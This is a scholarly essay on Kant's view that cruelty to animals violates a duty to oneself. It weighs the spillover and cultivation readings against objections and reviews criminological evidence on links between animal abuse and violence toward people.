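Kant uses "analogy" more strictly than most people do. In the *Prolegomena* (1783, 4:357), he says that an analogy is a perfect similarity between two relations, and that the things related may be completely unlike, as in arithmetic, where 2 is to 4 as 50 is to 100 even though 2 is not much like 50. In the note of 1790, Kant compares animals that make things with human beings who do the same. Something in the beaver, which we call instinct, is related to its dam as a builder's reason is related to a house, but we can't infer from this that the beaver has reason.

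We can describe the old dog in the same way. Its attachment has the same relation to its years of service as a servant's loyalty has to his. Kant needs the dog to resemble a person closely in its conduct and feelings, or looking after it would do no more for the master's character than maintaining a tool would. But the dog can't have a will that obligates the master under a moral law, because then he would owe that care to the dog.

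Broadie and Pybus doubt that Kant is entitled to this middle position. They take him to argue that using animals as means leads people to use human beings as means. Only rationality, they say, could morally separate animals from other things, and Kant denies that animals have it. He would then have to say, absurdly, that using anything as a means, even a hammer, corrupts us.

Tom Regan replied that Kant forbids us to maltreat animals, not to use them as means. A blind man, for example, can use a guide dog while treating it with love and devotion. Fieldhouse objects that this leaves open what maltreatment is. She finds an answer in Kant's lectures, which suggest that it means unnecessary cruelty. Kant still has to explain why maltreating a dog is worse for us than maltreating a hammer. Müller explains that, for Kant, animals are a special kind of thing because they can feel pleasure and pain.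 Sympathy is displeasure at another's suffering or pleasure at another's joy, so we can sympathize with a dog but not with a hammer. I think this answers Broadie and Pybus, because whether a thing can engage our sympathy is a different question from whether it can place us under a duty.

People are grateful to an old dog because it has done something for its master and also feels and seems attached to him, which makes its service look like goodwill. A wild deer can suffer, but it has done nothing for anyone, so nobody is grateful to it. A car may serve its owner for twenty years without feeling anything, and a robot dog would imitate the real dog's service without the feeling.

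Sargentis sees a further difficulty. Kant defines gratitude as honouring a person for a kindness (6:454), and says the feeling that goes with it is respect for the benefactor. But an animal is not a person, and Kant thinks only persons can be objects of respect. Sargentis answers that we cultivate our respect for persons by acting gratefully toward domestic animals, which seem to us suitable objects of gratitude.

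It is a little odd to practise respect on something that one cannot respect. The idea of practice is easier to accept if the master is practising something simpler, such as remembering a benefit and returning it when he has nothing more to gain. Schoenecker, in *Sympathie als praktische Teilnehmung*, notes that Kant lists gratitude among the duties of love, along with beneficence and sympathetic participation, so gratitude involves more than respect. An old dog also gives its master good practice, because it can no longer work for him and cannot complain if he neglects it.

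*Kant on Our Duty to Animals* (2018), a short essay defending Kant, makes a similar point about habits. People use the same skills and habits with a dog as with one another. If someone values loyalty in his friends but considers it worthless in his dog, we may wonder how much he really values it in his friends. This is plausible as psychology, though a consistent Kantian could reply that he values his friends' loyalty because they chose it.

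### Do animals act on the same principles?

In the lecture, Kant also makes the stronger claim that we have duties to animals if their acts are analogous to human acts and "spring from the same principles". Broadie and Pybus, who quote this passage from Infield's translation, object that it contradicts the *Groundwork*, where Kant says that only a rational being can act in accordance with principles. In their view, he has excluded animals from morality and then tried to bring them back in covertly.

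The objection depends partly on the translation. Peter Heath's later version keeps the Latin word in the notes, *principium*, which can mean a source or ground as well as a rule that someone follows. Sargentis argues that the shared *principium* can't be reason or instinct, since Kant thinks these are radically different. It can't be the power of choice either, because sensory impulses determine an animal's choice, whereas a human being's is free. He looks for it in the relation between causes and effects, and ultimately in the animality we share with other animals. In human beings, animality contributes to moral goodness when it is joined with reason. We therefore tend to see animals' behaviour as if it fell under the moral principle that governs ours, although animals can't adopt any principle.

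A simpler reading is that some human acts and some animal acts have the same natural source. Parents of many species look after their young, and Kant says in the same lecture that the more we observe this in animals, the more we love them. This reading removes the contradiction, but it doesn't fit the word "merit" well. In the *Groundwork* (4:398), Kant says that a man who helps others because he enjoys it deserves praise and encouragement, but his action has no moral worth. Fieldhouse suggests that for Kant a dog that rescues someone from a burning building is at best like a person who does the right thing out of sentiment. If so, the old dog's service is more like good nature than merit. That may still be enough for Kant, since people feel grateful to the good-natured.

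Kant couldn't accept a much closer resemblance between dogs and humans. If dogs could act on the moral law itself, they would be persons, and the master would owe his dog its reward. Nelson notes in *Kantian Animal Moral Psychology* that most philosophers and scientists think animals lack the reflection that moral thought requires, while David Hume, Charles Darwin and the primatologist Frans de Waal were willing to grant them some of the building blocks of moral thought. Kant could accept that animals have these building blocks without counting them as persons.

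Wolf thinks Kant has to choose between the analogy and his sharp line between humans and animals. If the line is sharp, she sees no reason why our treatment of animals should affect our morality toward people. If the similarities are extensive enough to have this effect, she finds it hard to see why we can't behave well or badly toward the animals themselves. She adds that we reward people because they have a right to it, and that animals living and working with humans develop at least a basic understanding of their duties and rights. To extend the principle of reward to these animals, Kant would have to replace his idea of reason with an empirical one that allows degrees. Sargentis replies that an analogy is not an identity, so Kant can keep both the analogy and the line. This is a good reply to the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't show that Kant drew the line in the right place,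 and Wolf's working animals are the hardest cases for him.

### Is the analogy a mistake?

Fieldhouse objects that Kant asks us to use an analogy he considers mistaken. She argues that if people connect animal suffering with human suffering only because they are confused, they should learn to stop. She calls Kant's approach "damage control, rather than prevention", because he accepts the confusion and tries to keep it from harming our feelings for other people.

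Kant doesn't think the analogy itself is mistaken. He says that we infer "quite correctly" that animals act on representations, and he believes that they suffer. The amphiboly is the further step of concluding that we owe something to the animal. A man can notice that his dog's behaviour resembles loyalty, be moved by it, and look after the dog without drawing that conclusion. Fieldhouse conflates the analogy with this conclusion when she describes the amphiboly as a "mistaken analogy".

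Sargentis gives her objection some support, because he argues that the analogy is the source of the amphiboly. We see animals behave somewhat as we do, so we mistake duties with regard to them for duties to them. He therefore thinks that the analogy only seems to play a positive role in Kant's account and really plays a negative one. He adds that Kant ranks analogy with induction as a way of reaching mere conjectures, tolerable only in empirical science. His account of the amphiboly convincingly explains why we feel that we owe animals something, which §16 does not explain. But a good inference can lead people to a bad one without being bad itself. Whales do resemble fish in having fins, even though the resemblance leads some people to conclude wrongly that whales are fish.

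Sargentis also argues that the confusion does no moral harm, since someone who thinks he owes his dog a decent old age has only added to his duties. Kant could have treated the confusion as a useful illusion, but Sargentis thinks Kant's commitment to critical thinking required him to expose it. If the confusion is harmless, there is less reason to train people out of the feelings that produce it.

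According to Fieldhouse, James Skidmore argues that sympathy for animals can distract us from our real duties, so a Kantian should try to reshape it to fit the moral difference between animals and persons. He thinks people can do this because their sympathies often follow their moral beliefs. Some people feel acute sympathy for human embryos, for example, while others see them as inconsequential tissue. Fieldhouse adds the case of a researcher who has to injure and poison animals to help people. He can unlearn his sympathy for the animals, or he can keep it and harm them anyway, which on Kant's account would damage his sympathy for human beings.

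Skidmore's example shows that sympathy varies with belief, but it doesn't show that someone can remove his sympathy for animals without losing any of the rest. An embryo doesn't cry out or follow people around, so it is probably easier to stop feeling sympathy for an embryo than for a dog. If the researcher did remove only his sympathy for animals, though, Kant's reason for kindness to animals would no longer apply to him. He could have his old dog shot without damaging any quality he needs in dealing with people.

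## How cruelty to animals is supposed to damage the person who is cruel

In §17 of the Doctrine of Virtue (6:443), Kant argues that cruelty to animals dulls a person's sympathy, weakening a natural predisposition and gradually destroying it. His argument is about most people, since a man who could have his faithful dog shot without losing any feeling for people would be unusual.

### How sympathy works

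A few pages later, Kant returns to this predisposition, our sympathy with the joys and sufferings of others (6:456–457). Müller points out that someone who sympathizes with a friend's toothache doesn't need to feel a similar pain, or even imagine one. She only has to feel bad because her friend does. So people can sympathize with animals whose experiences are very unlike their own, as long as they can tell whether the animal is enjoying itself or suffering.

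According to Müller, sympathy depends on a link between seeing that another being is suffering and feeling bad about it, and a second link between feeling bad and intending to help. A carter who sees his horse struggling, feels sorry for it and lightens the load shows both. A man who enjoys hurting the horse damages the first link, because he is training himself to respond to pain with pleasure. Someone who pities the horse every day but never lightens the load damages the second.

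Kant cares about sympathy, although he is famous for praising people who act from duty and not from feeling. In the *Groundwork* (4:398–399), he admires a man who is cold by temperament but helps others because he ought to. But Kant doesn't expect most people to manage this reliably. He says that nature gave us sympathy to do what the thought of duty alone might not accomplish, and he tells his readers not to avoid sickrooms, debtors' prisons and the places where poor people live just to spare themselves painful feelings.

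The whole argument goes like this:

1. Human beings have a duty to promote the happiness of others.
2. Sympathy helps them to fulfil it.
3. The sympathy they feel for animals is the same capacity as the sympathy they feel for people.
4. Cruelty to animals weakens this capacity.
5. Each person owes it to himself to preserve the capacities that help him do his duty.
6. So each person owes it to himself not to be cruel to animals.

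Steps 2, 3 and 4 are claims about human psychology. Kant says little to defend step 3, though the argument fails without it. If people had separate capacities for sympathy with animals and sympathy with people, they could lose the first and still treat one another as well as before.

### Hogarth, Leibniz and the English juries

One of the examples Kant uses to support the argument in the Collins notes (27:459–460) is William Hogarth's series of engravings *The Four Stages of Cruelty* (1751). In it, Tom Nero tortures animals as a boy, beats a horse as a man and then murders his pregnant lover. After his execution, surgeons dissect his body. Kant recommends the series as a lesson for children. DRZE's *Brutalisation Argument*, a page from a German reference centre for ethics in the life sciences, connects the prints with the reasoning behind early animal protection laws.

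Kant's summary of Hogarth's prints is a little loose. He describes the middle stage of growing cruelty as a man driving his cart over a child. In the print, the driver of that cart is asleep, and Tom Nero is beating his own horse nearby. Because Tom is fictional, the engravings can only illustrate the claim that cruelty escalates.

Kant also told his students that butchers and doctors in England did not sit on juries, because being used to the sight of death had hardened them. This example causes trouble for him, because a butcher doesn't have to be cruel and a surgeon hurts people in order to heal them. If the sight of death is enough to harden someone, Kant ought to worry about surgery and about quick and painless slaughter, which he permits. It is also hard to see why visiting sickrooms should strengthen sympathy if working in them destroys it.

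Müller's two links suggest that the effect of seeing suffering on a person's sympathy may depend on whether the person can respond to it. A visitor to a sickroom can feel pity and act on it, for example by fetching water. But a butcher has to carry on with his work whatever he feels, and a surgeon before anaesthetics had to ignore his patient's screams to help him. This explanation would make the sickroom advice consistent with the claim about juries, but it would also mean that people can harm their sympathy without being cruel.

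Kant uses Leibniz, who put his worm back on its leaf, to show the process working in the other direction. He thinks a humane man would naturally be sorry to destroy such a creature for no reason, and that people who watch how animals care for their young find it hard to be cruel in thought even to a wolf. Unlike Hogarth's prints, which show what Tom Nero went on to do, the example illustrates Leibniz's character. It doesn't imply that he would have started hurting people if he had dropped the worm on the floor.

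### Two readings of the argument

Most critics have taken the Hogarth story as the model for Kant's whole position. On this spillover reading, cruelty to animals is wrong because it leads to mistreatment of people. Svoboda's *Duties Regarding Nature* (2012) calls this the dominant reading and attributes it to Tom Regan, Peter Singer, James Skidmore and Russ Shafer-Landau. It has good support in the lectures, where Kant says that a person who is cruel to animals becomes hard in his dealings with people too.

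On the cultivation reading, cruelty is wrong because it damages a capacity the agent has a duty to preserve, even if no one suffers for it later. Müller defends this reading by drawing on the Kant scholar Patrick Kain, who holds that people must always keep themselves in good moral condition. Müller adds that losing sympathy can also make someone miserly, arrogant or selfish, so Kant's worry isn't only that a person who torments animals will become cruel to people.

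Svoboda objects that the spillover reading reduces Kant's duty to refrain from cruelty to sensible advice. Someone could torture animals until he felt nothing for anybody and still keep his promises and help people in need, like the cold man whom Kant admires. On that reading, he would have made his duties harder to fulfil without failing in any of them.

On the spillover reading, a person who tortures animals could be doing wrong even before he has hurt anyone, if torturing animals made him seriously dangerous to people. Similarly, a man who drives home drunk does wrong even if he hits nobody, because he has no right to impose that risk on others. But the spillover reading gives no grounds for condemning a person whose cruelty to animals poses no danger to people.

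### Svoboda's account of moral perfection

Kant doesn't say in §17 which duty to oneself a cruel person violates. Svoboda works it out by elimination. Cruelty to animals need not involve suicide, lust or drunkenness, which violate a person's duties to himself as an animal being, or lying, avarice or servility, which violate his duties to himself as a moral being. A cruel person can still develop all his talents. That leaves the duty to increase one's own moral perfection (6:446), which requires people to try to act from duty alone and to fulfil all their duties. Human beings can never fully achieve this, so they must approach it by developing virtuous dispositions such as benevolence.

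Svoboda explains how the duty to become more benevolent, though imperfect, could still forbid cruelty outright. Someone who decides not to volunteer at an animal shelter misses one chance to become more benevolent but can take others, whereas torturing animals for fun makes a person less benevolent, which is contrary to the duty's aim.

The elimination leaves out the possibility that cruelty, like lying and servility, violates a perfect duty, which might be the case if Baranzke is right about the placement of §17. Kant distinguishes negative duties to oneself, which concern moral self-preservation, from positive duties to make oneself more perfect (6:419). The ban on cruelty fits better under self-preservation, and kindness to strays under self-improvement. Svoboda could accept this without changing much, since he argues against cruelty on the grounds that it makes people worse than they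 already are.

Svoboda develops the account in a later paper, *A Reconsideration of Indirect Duties Regarding Non-Human Organisms* (2014). He proposes that anyone who knowingly causes unnecessary harm to an animal or plant erodes a virtue, develops a vice, or both. Harm is unnecessary if its purpose is trivial, or if some reasonable and less harmful means would achieve the same purpose. His conclusion depends on this principle, but he claims only that it is plausible.

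The principle may be a causal claim that people who do needless harm tend to become less benevolent afterwards, which seems likely for many people but not for everyone. Or it may be a claim about what benevolence is, that a person who knowingly does needless harm is to that extent not benevolent. The second claim needs no evidence from psychology, but it makes cruelty part of what is bad about a person's character rather than something that damages it. One remark in the lectures suggests the second reading. Kant says that a master who turns out his dog when it can no longer earn its keep always shows a small mind, and an act can reveal such a defect without making it worse.

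### The last human being

Suppose a plague has killed everyone except one man. He knows he will never meet another person, and he passes the time by tormenting a dog.

The spillover reading can't explain why it is wrong for the last man to be cruel to his dog, since there are no other people left for him to mistreat. The cultivation reading seems to do better. Kain argues that people must keep themselves in good moral condition no matter what, and Müller says that the duty to cultivate sympathy holds whether or not we will ever need to rely on it. So the last man still owes it to himself to leave the dog alone.

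But Kant says sympathy is valuable because it is useful in our relations with other people, and the last man has no such relations. Müller himself says that cruelty damages a tool in humanity's toolbox and not humanity itself. It isn't obvious that anyone has to maintain a tool he knows he will never use again. A surgeon alone on an island for life has no duty to practise her stitches. The duty not to get drunk is different, because the last man still needs a clear head to govern himself.

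Kant could reply that nobody is ever certain of being the last human, and that a person should be ready for whatever duties may come. That is sensible advice for real people, but it doesn't address the example. Svoboda's account gives a better answer. If benevolence is part of moral perfection, and not just an aid to fulfilling duties, then the last man makes himself a worse person by tormenting the dog. But Kant calls sympathy a natural predisposition that serves morality, which sounds closer to Müller's view of it as a tool. The cultivation reading can therefore condemn the last man only by valuing a sympathetic character more highly than Kant does in §17.

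### Why should a permissible act brutalize anyone?

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick discussed the view that killing animals for pleasure is unobjectionable in itself but has an "undesirable moral spillover". He asked why, if people may do anything to animals, killing them should brutalize someone who keeps the line between animals and persons clearly in mind. He didn't name Kant, but many readers have applied the question to him.

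Müller replies that, for Kant, every cruel act violates a duty to oneself, even if no other person comes to harm, so Kant isn't claiming that an innocent act has terrible effects. Müller adds that such a claim would be coherent anyway. If violent films made people violent, it would make sense to say that watching them was harmless in itself but bad because of the effects.

The philosopher Tzachi Zamir suspects that cruelty could damage our humanity only if it already wronged the animal. Müller answers that cruelty damages sympathy, a natural capacity, but leaves intact a person's ability to recognize and act on duty. A person can damage a natural capacity without wronging anyone else, for example by ruining his hearing with loud music.

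These replies clear Kant of inconsistency, but they don't fully answer Nozick. Kant holds that cruelty violates a duty to oneself *because* it dulls sympathy, so he can't use that violation to explain why it dulls sympathy. He needs a psychological explanation, and the obvious one is that people feel sympathy in response to what they see and hear, before they think about moral status. A man may believe that a dog is not a person and still flinch when it screams. If he teaches himself not to flinch, he may flinch less at human screams too.

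Svoboda adapts a case from Shafer-Landau in which the spillover reading might fail. He imagines a "principled anthropocentrist" who has trained himself to distinguish sharply between humans and animals and regards harm to animals as morally irrelevant. This man regularly tortures kittens for amusement but treats people as well as ever, so the spillover reading gives him no reason to stop. Svoboda thinks his own account does, because the man knowingly causes unnecessary harm and so erodes his benevolence.

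The case makes it doubtful whether the torture erodes anything in such a man. A defender of the cultivation reading might say that he damaged himself earlier, when he trained himself to feel nothing for a screaming kitten. That is a loss if sympathy for kittens is worth having in itself. But if it is valuable because it helps him treat people well, and he treats them just as well as before, he seems to have lost nothing that he had a duty to keep. So Nozick's objection still holds on the cultivation reading for anyone who can keep his sympathy for animals separate from his sympathy for people. It has much less force for ordinary people, who probably can't.

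### What if cruelty made us kinder?

Allen Wood illustrates the same weakness with an example, quoted by Timmermann, of a world in which people who tortured animals became much kinder to one another, perhaps because it gave them an outlet for their aggression. In that world, Wood says, Kant's argument would seem to make it a duty "to inflict gratuitous cruelty on puppies and kittens". Timmermann agrees that the connection between cruelty to animals and unkindness to people is contingent, but he thinks Kant is probably right about the world we live in.

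"Duty" may be too strong a word. If we can cultivate kindness to people in many ways, refraining from torturing kittens would be only one of them, and people who preferred to visit the sick could do that instead. The argument would then permit torturing kittens, which is a serious objection to it.

The cultivation reading doesn't solve the problem by itself. If torturing kittens strengthened a person's sympathy for people, then on Müller's version of the argument he would be maintaining a disposition that helps him act morally towards people. Müller, who rejects Kant's position, gives some less fanciful examples. In one, he takes a cat for a drive, mistakes its panicked panting for an excited smile, feels sympathetic pleasure, and decides to take the cat out more often. He is practising a response that would be right for a smiling human being, so Kant has no grounds to object, even though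 the cat is terrified.

People who work with suffering animals can also develop compassion fatigue, which leaves them unable to sympathize. Müller argues that Kant would have to tell them to look away, even if they could have helped the animals by continuing to look. This is close to Wood's example, since what is good for the animals is bad for their helpers' sympathy, and it requires no change to human psychology. Kant could answer that a nurse close to exhaustion should also rest, so that she can go on helping her patients. But the nurse has a duty to her patients that limits how long she may stay away, and on Kant's theory nobody has such a duty to the animals.

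Svoboda can give a better reply. He answers the charge that it is selfish to treat animals well for the sake of one's own virtue by arguing that a person can't become benevolent without sincerely caring about the welfare of others. Someone who tries to be a good friend but ignores what his friend needs has missed the point of friendship. By the same reasoning, a man can't make himself benevolent by torturing kittens, because torturing them for his own improvement shows that he doesn't care about them.

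This works only if benevolence includes concern for animals. The people in Wood's world could say that they are trying to become benevolent to human beings, and that the torture helps. Svoboda would have to answer that benevolence limited to human beings is incomplete, and it is hard to see why unless the kittens' suffering mattered in its own right. Wood's objection therefore still holds against the version of the cultivation reading closest to Kant's text. Svoboda's version can avoid it, but only by giving animals more importance than Kant meant to.

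The objection proves less than it appears to. Most duties about looking after oneself would change if human nature changed. If wine made people think more clearly, there would be no duty to stay sober, and nobody treats this as an objection to Kant. People react differently to the kittens because they think the kittens' pain counts against torturing them, whatever effect the torture has on anyone's character.

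### Can a duty rest on a fact about psychology?

Broadie and Pybus object that Kant rests this duty on human psychology. In *Kant's Treatment of Animals*, they also explain why his usual test for a duty, whether everyone could act on a principle without contradiction, wouldn't help him. They find no contradiction in everyone acting on the principle of always treating animals as if they couldn't suffer.

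A duty to oneself can depend on facts about human beings, as the duty to stay sober shows. But Broadie and Pybus are right that such a duty applies only to beings with a certain psychology. A rational being who had never felt sympathy, and who treated persons well from respect alone, would have no sympathy for cruelty to damage. Kant could accept this, since he is describing the duties of human beings. The result is still uncomfortable, because a dog would suffer just as much from such a being's cruelty.

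Their objection about the hammer fails on both readings. Regan's distinction between using animals and maltreating them already answers it, since hitting a nail involves no suffering that a person could learn to ignore. Müller adds that even a habit of using people as means need not be wrong, because someone might only have learned to notice how others could be useful to him.

Baranzke's version of the contingency objection is more damaging. She points out that if somebody proved that maltreating animals had no effect on how people treat one another, the spillover argument would give no reason to forbid it. She therefore looks for Kant's main argument in the dignity that perfect duties to oneself protect. Müller also thinks Kant's argument doesn't depend on whether cruelty to animals leads to cruelty to people.

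He is right about that claim, but the cultivation reading still needs evidence. The spillover reading depends on two causal claims: that cruelty to animals dulls sympathy, and that people with dulled sympathy treat others worse. The cultivation reading needs the first claim in full, but only a weaker form of the second, that sympathy generally helps people do their duty, because it doesn't require that any particular person will go on to hurt someone. If people who tormented animals turned out to be as sympathetic as everyone else, and stayed that way, this would count against the cultivation reading too. Evidence that they are more often violent toward people would support it only indirectly, since they may have lacked sympathy before they harmed any animal.

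## The evidence that cruelty to animals and violence to people are linked

Since the 1960s, psychologists and criminologists have studied whether people who hurt animals also hurt people, and many now call the connection "the Link". They mostly wanted to know whether a boy who torments cats will become a dangerous man, and few had Kant in mind, so they have tested Hogarth's story about Tom Nero much more thoroughly than Kant's claim about sympathy.

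Kant's psychological premise contains several claims, and writers on the link between animal cruelty and violence to people often treat evidence for one claim as evidence for the others. The spillover reading, on which cruelty is wrong because it leads to mistreatment of people, depends on more of these claims than the cultivation reading, on which cruelty is wrong because it damages a capacity the agent has a duty to preserve.

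| Claim | Does the spillover reading need it? | Does the cultivation reading need it? |
|---|---|---|
| People who are cruel to animals are more often violent to people | Yes | No, though it would be a hint |
| The cruelty to animals comes first | Yes | Only that it comes before some loss of sympathy |
| The cruelty makes the person more violent | Yes | Only that it dulls sympathy |
| Kindness to animals makes people kinder to one another | No | Not for the ban on cruelty, but a duty to practise kindness on animals would need it |
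| Lawful killing, such as slaughter, hardens people too | No | No |

Kant made the last claim himself when he spoke of English butchers, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

### Do the two go together?

In the best-known comparison, *The Relationship of Animal Abuse to Violence and Other Forms of Antisocial Behavior*, Arnold Arluke and colleagues (1999) compared the criminal records of 153 people prosecuted for cruelty by a Massachusetts animal protection society with those of 153 neighbours, each matched to an abuser by sex and approximate age. Of the abusers, 37% had a record of violent crime, compared with 7% of the neighbours. Because the pairs came from the same neighbourhoods, local poverty or heavy policing probably doesn't explain the gap. But the abusers were also about four times as likely to have a record for property crime and about three times as likely to have one for drugs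 or disorderly conduct, so their cruelty to animals was one part of a wider pattern of lawbreaking. They were also an unusual group, because few people who hurt an animal ever face prosecution.

*Correlates of Cruelty to Animals in the United States* (Vaughn and colleagues, 2009) used interviews with more than 43,000 adults from a national survey, of whom 1.8% said they had ever been cruel to an animal on purpose. Those who admitted it were more likely to report every other kind of antisocial behaviour in the survey. They also more often had alcohol problems or a history of conduct disorder, a diagnosis for children who persistently break rules and harm others.

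The figure of 1.8% is hard to believe, though. *Juveniles and Animal Abuse in Finland* (Vähä-Aho and Kaakinen, 2024) cites surveys in which 7% of French teenagers, 12% of Swiss teenagers and 13% of Scottish teenagers admitted to hurting an animal. Countries may differ, but many of the American adults had probably forgotten what they did as children or didn't want to tell an interviewer. If the people who will admit to cruelty are also those who will admit to robbery, the survey exaggerates the connection between the two.

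Studies of prisoners have a similar weakness, since they usually ask men to remember their childhoods, and a convicted killer may have less to lose by admitting that he tortured a cat. In *Animal Cruelty*, Merz-Perez and Heide (2004) reported that 25 of 45 violent inmates at a maximum-security prison had abused an animal, compared with 9 of 45 non-violent inmates. The difference is large, but it comes from a small and extreme sample.

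Patterson-Kane and Piper (2009), in *Animal Abuse as a Sentinel for Human Violence*, combined this study with many others and got a much less striking result. When they pooled 25 groups of males, they found that 36% of the violent ones and 37% of the ordinary ones had abused an animal at least once. The pooled figures don't prove that violent and ordinary males are alike, because the groups varied so much. Among the ordinary groups, the rate ranged from 4% to 72%, so a researcher could find almost any difference by choosing which groups to compare. In the ten studies with a properly matched comparison group, 25% of the violent people had abused an animal, compared with 14% of the others.

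The association is real but modest, and most of the violent people had no known history of hurting animals. For comparison, Patterson-Kane and Piper calculated from seven studies that 37% of males and 15% of females had abused an animal. That gap is wider than the one between violent and non-violent people, but it does not justify concluding that a man is probably an animal abuser.

The result also depends on what researchers count as abuse. Many follow the psychologist Frank Ascione, who defined it as socially unacceptable behaviour that intentionally causes an animal unnecessary suffering or death. Patterson-Kane and Piper object that this definition depends on what a society disapproves of rather than on what the animal experiences. It leaves out hunting and slaughter, however painful. And since people who break one social rule tend to break others, such a definition would produce some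 association between animal abuse and crime even if hurting animals had no effect on anyone's character. Kant thinks that a man hardens himself by ignoring an animal's suffering, which should happen whether or not his neighbours approve.

Police records also combine very different offences. According to LSE's *Understanding the differences between intentional animal cruelty and neglect* (2022), two thirds of the incidents in one set of American data were cases of neglect, which rarely occurred alongside another crime. Intentional abuse, mostly committed by younger men, was associated with violent crime. This fits Kant's view fairly well, because an old woman with forty starving cats may be short of money or unable to cope, without having learned to ignore suffering.

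The association looks strongest in violent homes. *Animal Cruelty and Neighborhood Conditions* reports a comparison in which 53% of abused women reported cruelty to pets, compared with 13% of women who had not suffered abuse. *Conceptualising Animal Abuse with an Antisocial Behaviour Framework* collects studies from several countries in which between 26% and 79% of abused women said that their partner had hurt or killed a pet. Many of these women were living in shelters, so the figures describe the worst cases. The figures also support Kant less than they seem to, because a man who kills his wife's cat to frighten her is using the cat to attack her. The cruelty to the animal is then part of the violence to the person, and neither has led to the other.

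### Does one lead to the other?

Tom Nero's progression from cruelty to animals to violence against people is an example of what criminologists call the violence graduation hypothesis. Patterson-Kane and Piper report that Arluke's team looked for this progression in their sample and found that animal abuse did not regularly come before violence toward humans. The finding is evidence against the hypothesis but doesn't settle the matter, because a court record gives the date of a prosecution, not of the first cruel act. A man convicted at thirty of beating his dog may have been torturing frogs at nine.

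Some advocates have stopped defending the idea that people abuse animals first and then "graduate" to humans. The Animal Legal Defense Fund, an American campaigning group, concedes in its factsheet *Animal Cruelty's Link to Other Forms of Violence* (2024) that this progression does not always occur. The factsheet describes animal cruelty as one of several antisocial behaviours that a person may engage in at the same time or over the course of a life. The concession carries some weight because an advocacy group has reason to prefer the more alarming version.

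The best way to study whether cruelty to animals comes before violence to people is to follow the same people for years. The American project Pathways to Desistance interviewed 1,336 young offenders in eleven waves. Those who had been cruel to animals before the first interview were more likely to commit aggressive offences later, even after researchers allowed for age, race, sex and early behaviour problems. This finding favours Kant. But childhood cruelty predicted theft and other crimes for money equally well. If hurting animals made people violent by getting them used to pain and blood, we would expect cruelty to predict assault better than burglary.

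Vähä-Aho and Kaakinen cite meta-analyses by Glenn Walters, who found that animal abuse was linked about as closely to non-violent offending as to violent offending. They take this to support the deviance generalization hypothesis, which holds that cruelty to animals is one sign among many of a general tendency to antisocial behaviour, and that this tendency comes from a person's genes, family and friends.

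Their own study is one of the better ones because it used a representative sample of 5,674 Finnish pupils with an average age of fifteen. About 5% said they had hurt an animal on purpose. Each additional kind of property crime a pupil had committed raised the odds of having hurt an animal by 22%, and each step on a short scale of bullying raised them by 89%. For violent offences, such as assault or carrying a weapon, the increase was only 6%, which could easily be chance.

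This seems to count against the graduation hypothesis, but the model may hide part of what Kant had in mind. It tests whether violent pupils hurt animals more than other pupils who bully equally often and feel the same way about people hurting animals. If hurting animals makes pupils callous, and callous pupils become bullies, this comparison leaves that effect out. Bullying is also what one would expect from a person without much sympathy, since bullies pick on those weaker than themselves.

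Kantians can say something similar about theft, since losing sympathy need not make a person violent. A burglar may simply not care how his victims feel. So the finding that cruelty predicts theft as well as it predicts assault is stronger evidence against the Hogarth version of the spillover reading than against the cultivation reading. But it doesn't support the cultivation reading, because a general antisocial tendency would produce the same pattern even if the cruelty did no damage to sympathy.

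### Violent homes and difficult children

Suppose a father beats his son and the family dog. The boy starts kicking the dog when he is eight, and at twenty he hits his girlfriend. A survey would show that his cruelty to animals came before his violence to people, but his father's violence may have caused both. Researchers call this confounding. To find out whether kicking the dog made him more likely to hurt people, they would have to compare boys like him with boys who had equally violent fathers but left the dog alone.

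There is good reason to think that such homes explain much of the link. *Understanding and conceptualizing childhood animal harm*, a systematic review of 69 publications from 2010 to 2020, found that children were more likely to harm animals if they had experienced violence or had watched someone else be cruel to an animal. In *Is Childhood Cruelty to Animals a Marker for Physical Maltreatment*, McEwen, Moffitt and Arseneault (2014) asked whether a child's cruelty to animals was a sign that somebody was mistreating the child. Mothers in their British cohort of 2,232 children described 9% of the children as cruel to animals.

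Some children are impulsive, angry and hard to frighten from an early age, and this temperament, like a violent home, may lead them to hurt animals, steal and get into fights. Psychiatrists list cruelty to animals among the symptoms of conduct disorder, alongside fighting and theft. So when a study finds that children who are cruel to animals often have conduct disorder, part of that result follows from the definition, and it doesn't show that the cruelty caused the disorder.

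Recent research has focused more on people who saw animal cruelty as children than on those who committed it. *Integrating animal cruelty exposure into person-centered models of childhood adversity*, a 2025 survey of 1,072 people in the United States, found that childhood exposure to animal cruelty tended to occur alongside family violence. McDonald, Tomlinson and colleagues (2026) found more suicidal thoughts and attempts among adults who had grown up with both. These studies strengthen the case for family violence as a common background, but they don't test how cruelty affects the person who commits it.

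Schweiger (2026), in *From Childhood to Early Adulthood*, uses American police data on 7,553 perpetrators. The data cover each offender at only one point in time, so they can't show who started with animals. The newest evidence therefore supports roughly the same conclusion as the Pathways project. People who are cruel to animals commit more crimes of many kinds, but nobody has shown that the cruelty causes those crimes.

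This does not show that the cruelty has no effect. A boy from a violent home may be more likely to hurt a dog, and hurting the dog may still make him more violent toward people. The effects of the home and of the cruelty are hard to separate, because researchers cannot ethically assign children at random to torture animals.

### Why the association predicts so little about one person

Jegatheesan, Enders-Slegers and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Link between Animal Cruelty and Family Violence*, call violence toward animals "a strong predictor" of violence toward people, but warn against assuming that one always comes with the other. How well violence toward animals predicts violence toward people depends a great deal on how common violence is.

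Suppose that 500 of 10,000 men will commit a serious assault, and that the rates from Patterson-Kane and Piper's ten matched studies apply to the group. Then 125 of the 500 violent men (25%) have abused an animal, as have 1,330 of the other 9,500 (14%). Of these 1,455 men who have abused an animal, 125 are violent, or about 9%. Of the 8,545 who have never abused an animal, 375 are violent, or about 4%. So a man's history of animal abuse roughly doubles the risk that he is violent, but anyone who treated all such men as future attackers would be wrong more than nine times out of ten.

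Even a much stronger association would be of limited help in identifying violent men. If half of the violent men had abused an animal, they would make up 250 of the 1,580 animal abusers, or about 16%. This example has 19 non-violent men for every violent one, so even a fairly low rate of animal abuse among the non-violent men makes the violent men hard to pick out.

Only a tiny fraction of children who abuse animals must go on to shoot anyone, and this is the figure a worried teacher needs. People often confuse it with the fraction of shooters who abused animals, because they start from famous criminals. *Animal Abuse and Youth Violence* (Ascione, 2001) cites a study of nine American school shootings in which 5 of the 11 perpetrators had allegedly abused animals. Patterson-Kane and Piper worry about the practical results of this error, and describe a draft protocol in London under which animal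 welfare officers would report their concerns to child protection staff whenever they found a neglected animal in a home with children.

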